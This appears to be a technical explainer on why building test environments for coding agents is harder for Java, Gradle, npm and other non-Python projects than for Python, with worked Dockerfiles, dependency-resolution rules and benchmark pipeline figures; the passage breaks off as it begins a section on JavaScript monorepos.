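# Build systems and dependency resolution as the cost of non-Python environments for coding agents

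## What an executable environment contains, and how a Python one is built

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a code repository, edit the files and run commands. AI companies and research groups train and test such agents on tasks from real software projects, such as a bug that a user reported and a maintainer later fixed. Each task needs an executable environment, in which the project and its tests can run. The environment is stored as a container image, a file system from which a computer can start any number of identical, isolated copies. The image holds a snapshot of the repository, the right compiler or interpreter, the libraries that the project relies on (its dependencies), a working test suite and a command that runs the tests.

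The teams and automated pipelines that produce these images have not covered programming languages evenly. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes construction by hand as laborious and largely confined to Python. The usual explanation is that other languages' tools take more work to get running in a container than Python's installer pip and its test runner pytest. Java projects mostly use the build systems Maven or Gradle, JavaScript projects the package manager npm, Rust projects Cargo, and C and C++ projects often CMake or autotools. To judge this explanation, one has to know what building a Python environment involves.

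### What the tests decide

SWE-bench, which set the pattern for most later benchmarks, consists of 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories on GitHub, each paired with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, the agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood just before the maintainers merged the pull request, and edits the code. The harness (the program that administers the benchmark) then applies the agent's changes inside a container, runs the tests and grades the outcome, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*. The tests date from after the merge, and the agent does not see them while it works. In reinforcement learning, the test outcome serves as the reward.

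A wrong library version in the environment can make a correct fix fail, which lowers the agent's score in evaluation and penalizes the model for good work in training. Many different edits can fix the same bug, so comparing the agent's edit with the maintainer's is not a reliable substitute for running the code in a container. *SWE-Hub* (Qianfan Team, Baidu, 2026) says that whether a change is correct depends on the build system, the dependencies, the runtime and the tests together.

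A container also gives every attempt a clean start, so any files the agent deletes or packages it installs do not affect the next attempt. Separate containers also let each task have its own library versions, since two tasks from the same project, five years apart, may need versions that cannot be installed together.

Guo and colleagues state the builder's problem formally. Let R be the repository snapshot before the fix, and R_fix the same snapshot with the maintainer's fix applied. The builder has to find three things:

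- B, the base image, which supplies the operating system and usually the language runtime;
- P, the build process, a sequence of installation commands;
- T, the test configuration, which adds the new tests from the pull request and runs the test command.

Running P on B produces the environment S, written S = δ(B, P). A function ε then takes the value 0 if all the tests in T pass and 1 otherwise. The environment is usable for a task if

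ε(R, S, T) = 1 and ε(R_fix, S, T) = 0.

The fail-to-pass criterion requires tests to fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterward. Both conditions are necessary because every test fails in a container with nothing installed, and tests that never exercise the bug pass with or without the fix. Only an environment that runs the project properly, with tests that detect the bug, satisfies both. Guo and colleagues report the share of tasks that meet the second condition as the pass rate, and the share that meet both as the fail-to-pass rate.

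SWE-bench uses the results of individual tests. The SWE-bench team describes roughly the following procedure for its multilingual edition. A person checks out the right commit, runs the installation commands and runs the relevant tests, including the new ones. If the new tests already pass, the person discards the task. Otherwise, the person builds the code, applies the maintainer's fix, runs the tests again and extracts the lists of passing and failing tests from the log. An agent later has to pass the fail-to-pass tests, which show that the issue is fixed, and the pass-to-pass tests, which show that nothing else broke. A test that fails both before and after the fix is in neither list and doesn't affect the evaluation.

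Some builders use a weaker standard. The Qianfan Team call an environment ready once the test command runs deterministically and returns machine-readable results, whether or not the tests pass. That suits a pipeline that inserts its own bugs afterwards, but the number of environments that meet this standard is not comparable with a fail-to-pass rate.

### Four jobs that look like one

Setting up a project involves four separate jobs, and languages differ in which one causes trouble.

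The first component is the toolchain, which is the compiler or interpreter and its companion tools at particular versions. Code written in 2015 may not run on an interpreter released this year.

Dependency resolution means choosing one version of every library the project needs, and of every library those libraries need, so that all the stated constraints hold. Sometimes this is impossible. In an example from pip's *Dependency Resolution*, one package needs `package_water` at version 2.4.2 or later but below 3.0.0, while another needs exactly 2.3.1, so pip cannot install the two together. To find a solution, pip tries the newest version of each package first, and when two choices conflict, it goes back and tries an older one. Astral's *Resolver internals*, which documents the installer uv, classes the problem as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in the worst case, but it notes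 that in practice most of the time is spent loading package information. A lockfile avoids the search by recording the exact versions that an earlier resolution chose, so the installer only has to fetch them.

Building turns source code into something the machine can run. A build system is the program that directs this process, compiling, linking and packaging the project in the right order and with the right options. Building may also involve native dependencies, which are compiled libraries, usually written in C or C++, that must either already exist on the system or be built during installation.

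Running the tests takes separate work because the command differs from project to project and the tests may need things the program does not, such as a test framework, a database or sample files.

All four have to be reproducible, which here means that the environment gives the same test results on every run without fresh downloads. People who distribute software often use the word for a stricter requirement on builds, that two builds of the same source produce identical bytes. An executable environment doesn't need this. A compiler that writes the current date into a program makes each build different, but usually doesn't affect the tests. Identical bytes don't guarantee the same test results either, since a test that contacts a public website can fail even if the image hasn't changed.

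Storing the finished image preserves an environment more reliably than storing only the recipe. Guo and colleagues define δ as a deterministic function, but the commands in P normally download packages, and the package index changes. Epoch AI warns that images built from the same recipe at different times may differ, or that the build may fail because a file has disappeared, so it published finished images. The Qianfan Team likewise ties every task to one image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's content.

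### A plain Python project

Take an invented library that calculates public holidays. Its code is pure Python, its tests use pytest, and its requirements file has one line, `python-dateutil>=2.8`. A Dockerfile, the text recipe from which the program Docker builds an image, could look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11-slim
WORKDIR /repo
COPY . .
RUN python -m pip install -r requirements.txt pytest
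RUN python -m pip install -e .
CMD ["python", "-m", "pytest"]
```

The `FROM` line sets the toolchain (B in the notation above) to a small Linux system with Python 3.11 and pip. The next two lines copy in the repository snapshot.

The first `pip install` resolves the dependencies. According to its documentation, pip installs the latest version of a package that satisfies the constraints. It therefore picks the newest version of `python-dateutil` from 2.8 upwards, then the newest suitable version of `six`, which `python-dateutil` requires. It does the same for pytest and its dependencies.

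The second `pip install` installs the project itself. There is hardly anything to build, because Python has no separate compile step that a developer must run. The `-e` option makes the installation editable, so Python loads the code straight from `/repo`. When the agent changes a file, the next test run uses the changed file, whereas a compiled project must first be rebuilt. The two `pip install` lines together are P.

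The last line is the test command, the main part of T. By default, pytest finds test files by their names, so many projects need no further configuration.

When such a setup goes wrong, the repair is often just as short. Guo and colleagues' system tried to run new tests from Home Assistant, a home-automation project, in an older environment of the same repository. Python stopped with the message that there was no module named `pyrainbird`. After `pip install pyrainbird`, the tests ran. The name in the error message was also the name to give the installer. Such direct repairs are part of why Python does well in Guo and colleagues' tests across languages.

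Much of the ease of building a Python environment comes from wheels. A wheel is a ready-made package containing exactly the files an installer has to copy into place, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* explains. The alternative is a source distribution, an archive of source code from which pip must first build a wheel. The difference is modest for a pure-Python package, where one wheel normally works on every operating system and Python version. It matters far more for packages with extension modules, which developers write in C, C++ or Rust for speed or to use an existing library. Wheels for these packages contain machine code that the publisher has compiled once for each operating system and processor type, and often for each Python version, so users don't need a compiler. A Python project can therefore depend on a lot of C code without its environment builder having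 to deal with a C build system.

### SWE-bench's three layers

SWE-bench has to do this more than two thousand times, and it saves work by stacking images. Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, each recording the changes one instruction made to the file system. Images with the same lower layers share them. When an instruction changes, Docker rebuilds its layer and the ones above it, and takes the rest from its cache.

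Epoch AI reproduces the recipes for one task from Django, a web framework, which its engineer picked at random:

| Image | What the recipe does for the Django task |
|---|---|
| Base | Starts from Ubuntu 22.04, installs system packages and conda |
| Environment | Creates a Python 3.6 installation with conda, then installs a long list of requirements with pip |
| Instance | Clones the Django repository, resets it to the task's commit, runs `pip install -e .` |

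Conda is a package manager that can install Python itself as well as Python packages. SWE-bench uses it to set the Python version in the environment image, so tasks from 2015 and 2023 can share a base image. Pip then installs the remaining dependencies. This approach depends on having one tool that can supply any version of the language and another that can install nearly everything else.

It also relies on neighbouring tasks needing nearly the same things, which is true for these repositories. The 850 Django tasks share only 12 environment images, and SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* gives a total of about 60 for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's measurements show how little differs between two tasks. The top layer of the Django image took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's git history. Moving the cloning step into the shared environment image cut the top layer to 40 MB. This and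 similar changes shrank the full collection of images from 684 GiB to 67 GiB.

### Where Python stops being easy

That Django recipe requires `asgiref >= 3.3.2`. This sets a minimum version but no maximum, and pip installs the newest compatible version, so the same line can produce a different environment next year. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's recipes generally leave versions open in this way.

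pip's *Repeatable Installs* describes ways to make a Python install repeatable, from loosest to strictest. A project can pin every package to an exact version. It can also add a hash for each file, so that pip rejects a package whose content has changed. Or it can bundle all its dependencies as wheels and install them without an index. These measures are optional, so a builder who takes an old snapshot gets whatever the maintainers chose at the time. Python also had no standard lockfile until recently. When Cannon (2024) proposed one in *PEP 751*, he counted at least five well-known tools that each did the job in their own way. The proposal was accepted on 31 March 2025, and most benchmark tasks come from project history before that date.

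Building old snapshots involves old tools. One Django task from 2015 runs on Python 3.5, for which conda installs pip 10. Epoch AI's engineer lost a day because a setting that disables the download cache in current versions of pip crashed the old ones. Epoch AI built all but four of the 2,294 images. That is a very good result, but the images cover only 12 popular repositories, whose installation commands had already been worked out for SWE-bench.

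Building the environment takes more work when no suitable wheel exists, because pip then downloads the source distribution and tries to build it. Real Python's *What Are Python Wheels and Why Should You Care?* shows this with uWSGI, a web server for Python applications that is distributed as source code, including extension modules. The slim base image in the example above has no C compiler, so adding one such package to the requirements file could break the build. A missing compiler can also stop pip before it has chosen any versions, since, as pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains, pip may have to build a source distribution to find its dependencies.

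Wheels also don't help with the repository under test, because the package index has wheels of published releases, while the agent works on an unpublished snapshot and changes it. If that repository contains extension modules, they must be compiled. One such project in SWE-bench is the plotting library matplotlib. For several of its versions, the recipe first uses the operating system's package manager to install a font library's development files, the video tool ffmpeg and a large part of the TeX typesetting system. In one task, the layer with these packages was 1.9 GB. pip cannot install these system packages, and the list of them in SWE-bench's configuration was written by hand for each version.

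## The documented rules of Maven and Gradle

Java source code must be compiled before it can run, unlike pure Python, but Java shares some of Python's advantages. The compiler produces code for a virtual machine rather than for one type of processor, so a jar (an archive of compiled Java classes) normally works on any operating system, much as a pure-Python wheel does. Most open-source jars are on Maven Central, a public repository where publishers can't change or delete a release. The difficulties come mainly from the version of the Java Development Kit (JDK), which contains the compiler and the virtual machine, from the plugins that carry out most build steps, and from repositories outside Maven Central.

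### Maven's project files

A Maven project has a file called `pom.xml`, its Project Object Model or POM. The POM identifies the project by three coordinates (a group, a name and a version) and lists dependencies by the same coordinates. To add JUnit 5, a test framework, a developer enters the group `org.junit.jupiter`, the name `junit-jupiter` and a version number. Setting the entry's scope to `test` restricts the library to compiling and running the tests. According to Apache Maven's *Introduction to the POM*, Maven by default expects the source code in `src/main/java` and the tests in `src/test/java`, and it downloads dependencies from Maven Central unless the POM names other repositories.

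For a project that keeps to these defaults, the Dockerfile is no longer than the one for the Python holiday library:

```dockerfile
FROM maven:3.9-eclipse-temurin-17
WORKDIR /repo
COPY . .
RUN mvn -B test -Dmaven.test.failure.ignore=true
CMD ["mvn", "-B", "--offline", "test"]
```

The base image supplies Maven 3.9 and JDK 17. The `RUN` line downloads the dependencies, compiles the code and runs the tests once. Its last option makes Maven continue when a test fails, so a failed test doesn't stop the image build.

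Many POMs inherit dependency versions, plugin settings and repository addresses from a parent POM. Maven looks for the parent first at a path in the source tree, then among the files it has already downloaded, then in the remote repositories, according to Apache Maven's *POM Reference*. If the parent exists only on a company server that Maven can't reach, Maven stops before resolving any dependencies, because it can't complete the project's POM.

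Larger projects often consist of modules, which are subprojects with their own POMs. A top-level POM lists the modules, and Maven builds each one after the modules it depends on. This makes it easy to build everything but harder to run a single test. The command `mvn -pl web -am test` tests the module `web` and the modules it needs. If the builder adds `-Dtest=HolidayTest` to select one test class, Maven's test plugin by default reports an error for any module without a class of that name, so the command needs another setting to disable this check. With pytest, the path of the test file is usually enough.

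### Which version Maven picks

Two libraries often need different versions of a third. Maven then uses what Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism* calls the "nearest definition", the version that is the fewest steps away from the project. The example there has a project A with this dependency tree:

```text
A
├── B
│   └── C
│       └── D 2.0
└── E
    └── D 1.0
```

D 1.0 is two steps from A, and D 2.0 is three. Maven uses D 1.0 because it is closer to A, even though it is older and C's developers asked for 2.0. If two versions are equally close, Maven uses the one declared first, so reordering two entries in a POM can change which version the project gets.

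Suppose C calls a function that first appeared in version 2.0 of D. The project still compiles, because Maven downloads C as a finished jar, but Java throws a `NoSuchMethodError` when a test reaches the call. Pip would reject this combination, but Maven treats a plain version number in a POM as what the *POM Reference* calls a soft requirement, which it may replace with another version. Square brackets make a requirement hard. `[1.0]` allows only version 1.0, and the build fails if no version meets all the hard requirements.

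Maven's own developers had this problem early on. According to an entry in Apache Maven's issue tracker, one part of Maven needed a newer version of the wagon library, but the core kept an older one because another component depended on it. The usual fix is to declare the wanted version directly in the project. A POM can also declare it in its `dependencyManagement` section, which sets the version wherever the library appears in the dependency tree. Apache Maven warns that this can force a library to run with an older version of its dependency than it needs.

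The rule is less of a problem for an environment builder than it looks, because the same POMs always give the same choice, so the maintainers ran their tests with the same odd combination of versions. Problems arise when the builder, or a language model doing the builder's work, adds or upgrades a dependency to fix something else and changes the distances in the tree.

Maven has no built-in lockfile. CHAINS, a software supply chain project at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, develops an add-on, maven-lockfile, that records an exact version and checksum for each dependency. Few old commits will contain such a file. The lack of a lockfile matters less than it would in Python, because Java developers usually write a single version number where a Python requirements file has a range such as `>=2.8`. A POM that uses only plain version numbers for releases on Maven Central should resolve to the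 same dependencies today as it did five years ago.

Version ranges are one exception. A requirement such as `[1.5,)` allows version 1.5 or anything later, and Maven picks the highest version that the other requirements permit, which may have been published last week.

Snapshots are the other exception, and they matter more for benchmarks. A version such as `1.1-SNAPSHOT` is a work in progress toward release 1.1, and its developers can replace it at any time. Apache Maven looks for a snapshot dependency in all remote repositories and downloads it again if the remote copy is newer than the local one. Repository operators commonly delete old snapshots after the release, so an old commit may depend on a snapshot that no longer exists. This rarely affects released versions of Java projects, because developers normally replace snapshot dependencies with releases before they publish. Benchmark tasks,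 however, come from commits between releases, when snapshot dependencies are in use. The builder can try substituting the eventual release, though its code may differ from what the maintainers tested at the time.

### Plugins are dependencies too

Maven does most of its work through plugins. One compiles the code, another called Surefire runs the tests, and another packs the jar. Each plugin has its own coordinates, and Maven downloads it together with its dependencies. The `dependencyManagement` section doesn't apply to plugins or their dependencies, according to Apache Maven's documentation, so fixing the version of every library in the project does not fix theirs.

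When a POM gives no version for a standard plugin, Maven uses its default. The Maven release in the image can therefore determine how the tests run, or whether they run at all. Maven 3.8 defaults to Surefire 2.12.4, which is too old to find JUnit 5 tests, so it runs zero tests and the build is reported as successful. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, ε is then 0 both before and after the fix, and the builder discards a task that may have been good.

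Upgrading Surefire in an old commit doesn't always help, because the test framework may have to be upgraded as well. Earlier versions of Surefire chose among several components for different test frameworks, but since version 3.6.0 one component runs all tests, according to Apache Maven's *Selecting Providers*. The change raised the minimum versions of the test frameworks JUnit and TestNG to 4.12 and 6.14.3, according to Apache Maven's release history.

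Plugins also cause a failure that appears only offline, and many builders want to run their environments offline. Maven's `dependency:go-offline` command is meant to download everything a build needs. The CHAINS researchers tried it on a minimal project that declared only JUnit 5.10.2 and Surefire 3.2.5. They started with an empty download folder, ran `go-offline` and then `mvn --offline test`. The test run failed because Maven could not find the `surefire-junit-platform` jar.

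That jar is a provider, which connects Surefire to a particular test framework. Surefire's POM doesn't list it. Just before the tests start, Surefire examines the project's test libraries, detects JUnit 5 and requests the matching provider from Maven. The provider then brings in further files, eight in all. CHAINS checked three commands that list or download dependencies, and none found any of the eight. A normal `mvn test` with network access downloaded them all.

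The problem dates back at least to Maven 2.0.9, when a user named Cimballi reported that `go-offline` left out another Surefire jar. A general report about missing plugin dependencies, Apache Maven's *go-offline / resolve-plugins does not resolve all plugin dependencies*, is marked "reopened" and has no resolution. The CHAINS researchers list other cases besides Surefire: the Failsafe plugin, which runs integration tests; extra tools attached to the compiler; and a plugin that fetches a different program for each operating system.

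The fix is to run the tests once while the network is still available, as the `RUN` line in the Dockerfile does. Compiling with the common option `-DskipTests` is not enough, because Surefire then never downloads its provider. In a project with several modules, Maven also needs the option to ignore test failures. Otherwise it stops at the first module with a failing test, without downloading what the later modules need.

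### Gradle's build file is a program

Gradle can download from the same repositories as Maven, but its build file is code in the programming language Groovy or Kotlin. It can contain conditions and loops, read files and call other programs. In this invented example, an environment variable decides which version of a library the project uses:

```groovy
def jacksonVersion = System.getenv("JACKSON_VERSION") ?: "2.12.1"

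dependencies {
    implementation "com.fasterxml.jackson.core:jackson-databind:${jacksonVersion}"
}
```

If the variable is not set, Gradle uses 2.12.1. If the maintainers set it to another version on their test server, an outsider who runs the same file without setting it gets different dependencies. A Maven POM can also refer to environment variables, but a Gradle script can contain any logic, so the only reliable way to find out what a Gradle project depends on is to run its build file. To do that, Gradle first has to download the plugins listed in the file, often from a separate repository called the Gradle Plugin Portal, and compile the script. An error in any of these steps stops the build before Gradle reaches the project's Java code.

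By default, Gradle resolves version conflicts by choosing the highest version anywhere in the tree. For project A above, it would choose D 2.0, while Maven chooses D 1.0. Gradle's choice works for C but may break E. The two tools also interpret some version ranges differently, and Apache Maven notes that this can produce different dependency trees from the same POM. For example, Maven includes the pre-release 2.0-rc1 in the range `[1.0,2.0)`. Replacing a Gradle build with a Maven one may therefore change the libraries that the tests run against.

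Gradle supports lockfiles, but projects have to enable them. Maintainers turn on dependency locking in the build file, and running Gradle with `--write-locks` then records the chosen versions. Gradle only introduced this feature in 2018, in version 4.8. As in Maven, exact version numbers make a lockfile less necessary, so it matters mainly for projects that use dynamic versions such as `1.+`, which means the newest version beginning with 1. If an old commit has dynamic versions and no lockfile, creating one now would only record today's versions.

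Most Gradle projects also include the Gradle Wrapper, a small script called `gradlew` with a settings file that names one Gradle release. Running `./gradlew test` downloads that release if necessary and uses it for the build, so the builder doesn't have to guess the Gradle version. Many Maven projects don't specify a Maven version in this way. The wrapper doesn't supply a JDK, so Gradle itself runs on the JDK in the image.

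### An old Gradle release on a new JDK

Gradle's documentation includes a compatibility matrix, which lists the first Gradle release that can run on each version of Java. Three of its rows are enough for an example:

| JDK in the image | Oldest Gradle release that runs on it |
|---|---|
| 11 | 5.0 |
| 17 | 7.3 |
| 21 | 8.5 |

Take an invented commit from March 2021 whose wrapper names Gradle 6.8.3. The builder puts it in an image with JDK 17 and runs `./gradlew test`. The script downloads Gradle 6.8.3, which starts to compile the build file and stops with an error that ends:

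```text
Unsupported class file major version 61
```

The message includes neither Gradle's version nor the JDK's. Each Java release has its own number for the format of compiled classes, and 61 belongs to Java 17. Gradle 6.8.3 is older than Java 17 and cannot read its classes. The error about the missing Python module in Guo and colleagues' example shows the fix, but to fix this one, the builder has to know what 61 stands for and which Gradle releases can handle it.

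The simplest repair is to change the base image to JDK 11, which Gradle 6.8.3 supports. Raising the wrapper to Gradle 7.3 would also remove this error but might cause others, because Gradle 7.0 dropped the `compile` keyword that older build files used to declare dependencies. The builder might then have to rewrite part of the repository under test. If the project's code needs a newer JDK than its Gradle release can run on, build files for Gradle 6.7 and later can specify a separate JDK for compiling and testing. The image then needs both JDKs.

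Gradle 9 needs JDK 17 or later to run, and Gradle 7.2 and earlier cannot run on those versions. No single JDK can run both, so a project that has moved from one to the other needs at least two JDKs to build its full history.

Maven projects have less trouble of this kind, because Maven itself runs on a wide range of JDKs, but the code can still be too old for the compiler. An example in the *POM Reference* sets a project's Java source level to 1.7, which JDK 21 rejects because its compiler supports nothing below 8. JDK 11 no longer includes some libraries that came with Java 8, such as the XML library JAXB, so code that uses them fails until the builder adds them as dependencies or goes back to JDK 8.

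*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) found such mismatches in practice. The researchers asked language models to write setup scripts for 665 Java and Kotlin projects, of which 397 used Gradle and 268 used Maven. The base image came with Java 11 and a tool for installing other versions. In a small sample of the scripts, a Java version mismatch was a common reason for failure. With GPT-4o, their best agent used an average of 77,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on each of these projects, compared with 59,000 on each Python project. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the longer logs from building and resolving dependencies.

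Mismatched Python versions also caused failures in the same study, so the problem is not unique to Java. With Gradle, though, the JDK must be compatible with both the project's code and the Gradle version specified in the project's wrapper.

### Repositories that have closed or changed

A correct build file can still fail because a repository has shut down. The largest case is JCenter, which many Gradle projects used instead of Maven Central and which was the default in new Android projects for years. JFrog, which ran JCenter, announced the closure in February 2021 and has redirected requests to Maven Central since August 2024. Old build files that call `jcenter()` still work if every library they need is also on Maven Central. Some developers published only to JCenter, so the builder has to find a copy of their libraries elsewhere or a later version under new coordinates. If neither exists,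 the builder can only remove the dependency or drop the task.

Maven Central stopped accepting unencrypted connections on 15 January 2020. Builds that use its `http://` address now fail with the error "501 HTTPS Required". Changing the address to `https://` fixes this, and recent Maven releases use the encrypted address by default. Repositories that don't support HTTPS are harder to use, because Maven has blocked unencrypted connections to outside servers by default since version 3.8.1, and Gradle 7 also refuses them unless the build file explicitly allows them. For these repositories, the builder has to use an older tool or override the block.

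Some jars were never public, and Apache Maven gives the example of a library whose closed-source licence keeps it out of the central repository. It suggests installing the jar by hand or setting up a private repository, but both require the builder to have the file. Even public packages can require an account. GitHub's package registry requires an access token for any Maven download, so a pipeline without one cannot build a project whose dependencies are hosted there.

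These failures affect old commits most, and they occur while the builder is making the image. Any package index could close, but Java projects are more exposed because they often name several repositories, while a typical Python project needs only one index.

### How SWE-bench-java and SWE-rebench V2 chose a JDK

For *SWE-bench-java*, the first Java version of SWE-bench, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2024) selected 19 of 70 candidate repositories and collected 1,979 issues with linked pull requests that changed test files. They then determined the environment for each issue by hand, reading the code and trying things out. They identified Maven or Gradle from the files in the repository, looked up the JDK version in the build configuration, and compiled the project to work out the commands.

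| Stage | Issues left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 19 repositories | 1,979 |
| Project compiles in the chosen environment | 308 |
| At least one fail-to-pass test, and no test that the fix breaks | 137 |
| Accepted by human reviewers | 91 |

Only about 16% of the issues got past the compilation stage. Zan and colleagues give one example of what they dropped there, repositories that need additional development tools such as the Android SDK. They don't break the losses down by cause, so we can't tell from the figure how many issues were lost to the wrong JDK, a missing library or a limit on people's time. The figure also covers just 19 repositories, so a single project that is hard to build could account for a large share of the loss.

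The 91 remaining issues come from six repositories, five built with Maven and one with Gradle. More than half are from one library, jackson-databind. That is a narrow basis for judging coding agents on Java, but these were the projects where the team could get the whole chain to work.

SWE-bench's scripts created a separate container for each issue, so Zan and colleagues had to download the same repositories and dependencies repeatedly. To avoid this, they made one local copy of each repository and planned a shared store for the dependencies. They also compiled parts of a project in advance to save time, but applying a patch afterwards sometimes broke the build, so they studied each project and wrote test commands specifically for it.

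*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for a working setup. Its pipeline collects tasks in 20 languages and has separate Java base images for JDK 11, 17 and 21. A setup agent, a language model that runs commands and reads the errors, works out how to install and test each repository. The resulting image contains all the dependencies, so the tests don't have to install anything over the network.

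Those three JDKs cover every Gradle release from 5.0 onwards. If a commit's wrapper specifies an earlier release, none of them is on the supported list, so the agent would have to install an older JDK itself, such as version 8.

To save work, the pipeline determines the setup once per repository, on the snapshot for its most recent task, and reuses it for the older ones. This should work well for a Maven project that has stayed on one Java version. It works less well for a Gradle project whose latest commit uses Gradle 9 on JDK 21 while its 2021 commits use Gradle 6.8.3. Unless the setup script chooses a JDK for each commit, the older tasks would fail before any test ran. Badertdinov and colleagues keep only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, so their pipeline would discard these, even though an image with JDK 11 might have been enough to run them.

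## The documented rules of npm and Cargo, with Go as a contrast

Lockfiles are rare in old Java commits but routine in JavaScript and Rust. npm has written `package-lock.json` by default since version 5 in 2017, and Rust's package manager, Cargo, has written `Cargo.lock` since before Rust 1.0. Both files record an exact version and a hash for every package from the public registry, so an old commit that includes one normally gets the same packages today as its maintainers did. The remaining failures come mostly from differences the lockfile doesn't control, in the runtime or compiler, the system C libraries and the package manager version. Some also occur because the commit has no lockfile.

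### npm's tree of packages

A JavaScript project lists its dependencies in `package.json`, usually as ranges. `^4.17.0` allows version 4.17.0 and anything later that is below 5.0.0. npm installs the packages in a folder called `node_modules`. When a file imports a package, Node.js (the runtime that executes JavaScript outside a browser) searches the nearest `node_modules` folder first and then those further up. Two versions of one package can therefore coexist. In an example from npm's older documentation, version 1.0 of package B is already at the top level when the developer adds package C, which needs B 2.0:

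```text
node_modules
├── B                 (1.0)
└── C
    └── node_modules
        └── B         (2.0)
```

C uses its own copy of B, and everything else uses 1.0. Pip would reject this combination, and Maven would pick one version for both.

According to npm's *package-lock.json*, the lockfile records each package's version, source, hash and place in this tree. Both `npm install` and `npm ci` install from the lockfile, but if it no longer matches `package.json`, `npm install` updates it while `npm ci` stops with an error. `npm ci` never writes to either file, so it is the safer choice for an environment. It can't silently change dependencies or leave a modified lockfile in the repository before the agent starts work.

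Both commands skip development dependencies if the environment variable `NODE_ENV` is set to `production`. The test framework is nearly always a development dependency, so a builder who reuses the project's deployment image may get a program that runs but can't be tested.

Some maintainers of JavaScript libraries deliberately leave the lockfile out of the repository so that they notice when a new release of a dependency breaks something. Without a lockfile, npm installs the newest versions that the declared ranges allow today. The `--before` option makes npm ignore anything published after a given date, so setting it to the commit date produces something close to what the maintainers had at the time.

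### Peer dependencies and the ERESOLVE error

Nested copies don't work for plugins. A plugin for the test framework Jest has to use the same copy of Jest as the project, so it declares Jest as a peer dependency, which means the project must supply a compatible version. npm versions 4 to 6 only printed a warning if the versions didn't match. npm 7 installs peer dependencies automatically and stops when it can't resolve a conflict between them, according to GitHub's *npm 7 is now generally available!*

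A developer on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, describes how this broke installation for a project tested on three versions of Node. The tests passed on Node 12 and 14, which come with npm 6. On Node 16.3.0, with npm 7.15.1, installation failed with an `ERESOLVE` error. The project used Jest 27, but the package `fake-mouse-event` declared a peer dependency on Jest 26. All three runs had this conflict, but only the newest npm treated it as an error. An environment builder who picks a base image for its Node version also picks npm's dependency resolution rules, often without noticing.

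npm's error message suggests the option `--legacy-peer-deps`, which ignores peer dependencies much as the older versions did. For an old commit this is usually the right repair, because the maintainers installed the project that way. But the lockfile doesn't record the option. npm's documentation warns that if a developer used it to create the lockfile, `npm ci` is likely to fail without it, and recommends saving the setting in the project's `.npmrc` file. If the maintainers didn't do that, the builder has to infer it from the error.

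### webpack 4 on a new version of Node

npm copies each package's `engines` field into the lockfile, but this field gives only a range of supported Node versions. By default, npm merely warns if the installed version falls outside that range. The range can also be wrong about Node versions released after it was written.

webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript files for the browser, is the best-known case. webpack 4 accepts Node 6.11.5 or later, which on paper includes every version since. Suppose a commit from 2020 locks webpack 4.44.2, and its test command bundles the code before running the tests. The builder uses an image with Node 20. `npm ci` succeeds, and every hash matches. Then `npm test` stops with:

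```text
error:0308010C:digital envelope routines::unsupported
```

webpack 4 identifies pieces of code by a hash, which it computes with an old function called MD4. It gets MD4 from Node, which gets it from the cryptography library OpenSSL. Node 17 switched to OpenSSL 3, where MD4 is off by default. The stack trace below the error leads to webpack, but the message itself mentions neither MD4 nor Node's version.

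The builder can fix this by going back to Node 16, or by keeping Node 20 and setting `NODE_OPTIONS=--openssl-legacy-provider`, which turns the old functions back on. Node 14 doesn't support that option and won't start when it is set, so the builder can't use the same setting for a repository's whole history. Projects that use webpack 4 only to publish their code, and test the source files directly, may never hit the error.

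pnpm, an alternative to npm, can close this gap. Since version 10.14, it can save an exact version of Node in the lockfile with a checksum, provided the project declares the runtime in `package.json` (Kochan, *pnpm 10.14*). The feature dates from 2025, so most of the history that benchmarks draw on predates it.

### Install scripts and node-gyp

npm packages can include scripts that run during installation. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that very few packages need them, and that most of those compile C or C++ code. Such a package is called a native add-on. npm compiles it with a tool called node-gyp, which needs a C++ compiler, the program `make` and Python. Old versions of node-gyp use a Python module called `distutils`, which Python 3.12 removed, so a JavaScript project can fail to install because the image's Python is too new.

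Some add-ons also need system libraries. The image-drawing package `canvas`, for example, relies on the C library Cairo. The publisher of `canvas` offers compiled copies for common platforms, but if none fits, the builder has to install Cairo's development files with the operating system's package manager.

JavaScript has no standard counterpart to Python's wheels, so publishers distribute compiled code in different ways. Some publish a separate npm package for each platform, so the lockfile covers the compiled files. Others use an install script that downloads the right file from a server. The lockfile then has a hash for the package containing the script but none for the downloaded file, and the server may no longer have that file a few years later.

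Install scripts can run any code, and attackers have used them to spread malware, so pnpm and npm have changed their defaults. In January 2025, pnpm 10 stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default, which Kochan (2025), in *pnpm in 2025*, calls the year's most significant shift. npm followed in July 2026 with npm 12, which runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has approved them in `package.json` (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). The same rule applies to the automatic node-gyp builds of packages that have no install script of their own.

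Old commits contain no list of approved scripts, so npm 12 skips the scripts, lists the affected packages and reports a successful installation. The tests then fail because Node can't find `canvas.node`, which the skipped script would have compiled or downloaded. A setup agent that reads only the last error might look for a missing package even though the package is already there.

The builder can approve the scripts, but this edits the repository's `package.json`. The option `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts` runs them without changing the file, though npm strongly discourages it. An npm release from the time of the commit also runs them without the edit. Either way, the scripts run as they did for the maintainers, including any malicious ones, so the build should run in an isolated container without passwords or access tokens.

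npm 12 has two other new defaults that affect old projects. It doesn't fetch dependencies from git repositories or from most web addresses outside the registry unless the user allows it. The `fake-mouse-event` package in the Qiita example came straight from GitHub, so npm 12 would block it whatever version of Jest the project used. npm 12 also ignores `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, an older name for the lockfile. If a commit has only that file, `npm install` resolves everything afresh, as though the project had never locked its dependencies. Renaming the file to `package-lock.json` is enough to fix this, since the format is the same.

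### Monorepos with pnpm or Yarn

Many larger JavaScript projects are monorepos, single repositories that hold several packages. A feature called workspaces links the packages to one another and gives them a shared lockfile. npm supports workspaces, but many monorepos use pnpm or Yarn instead.

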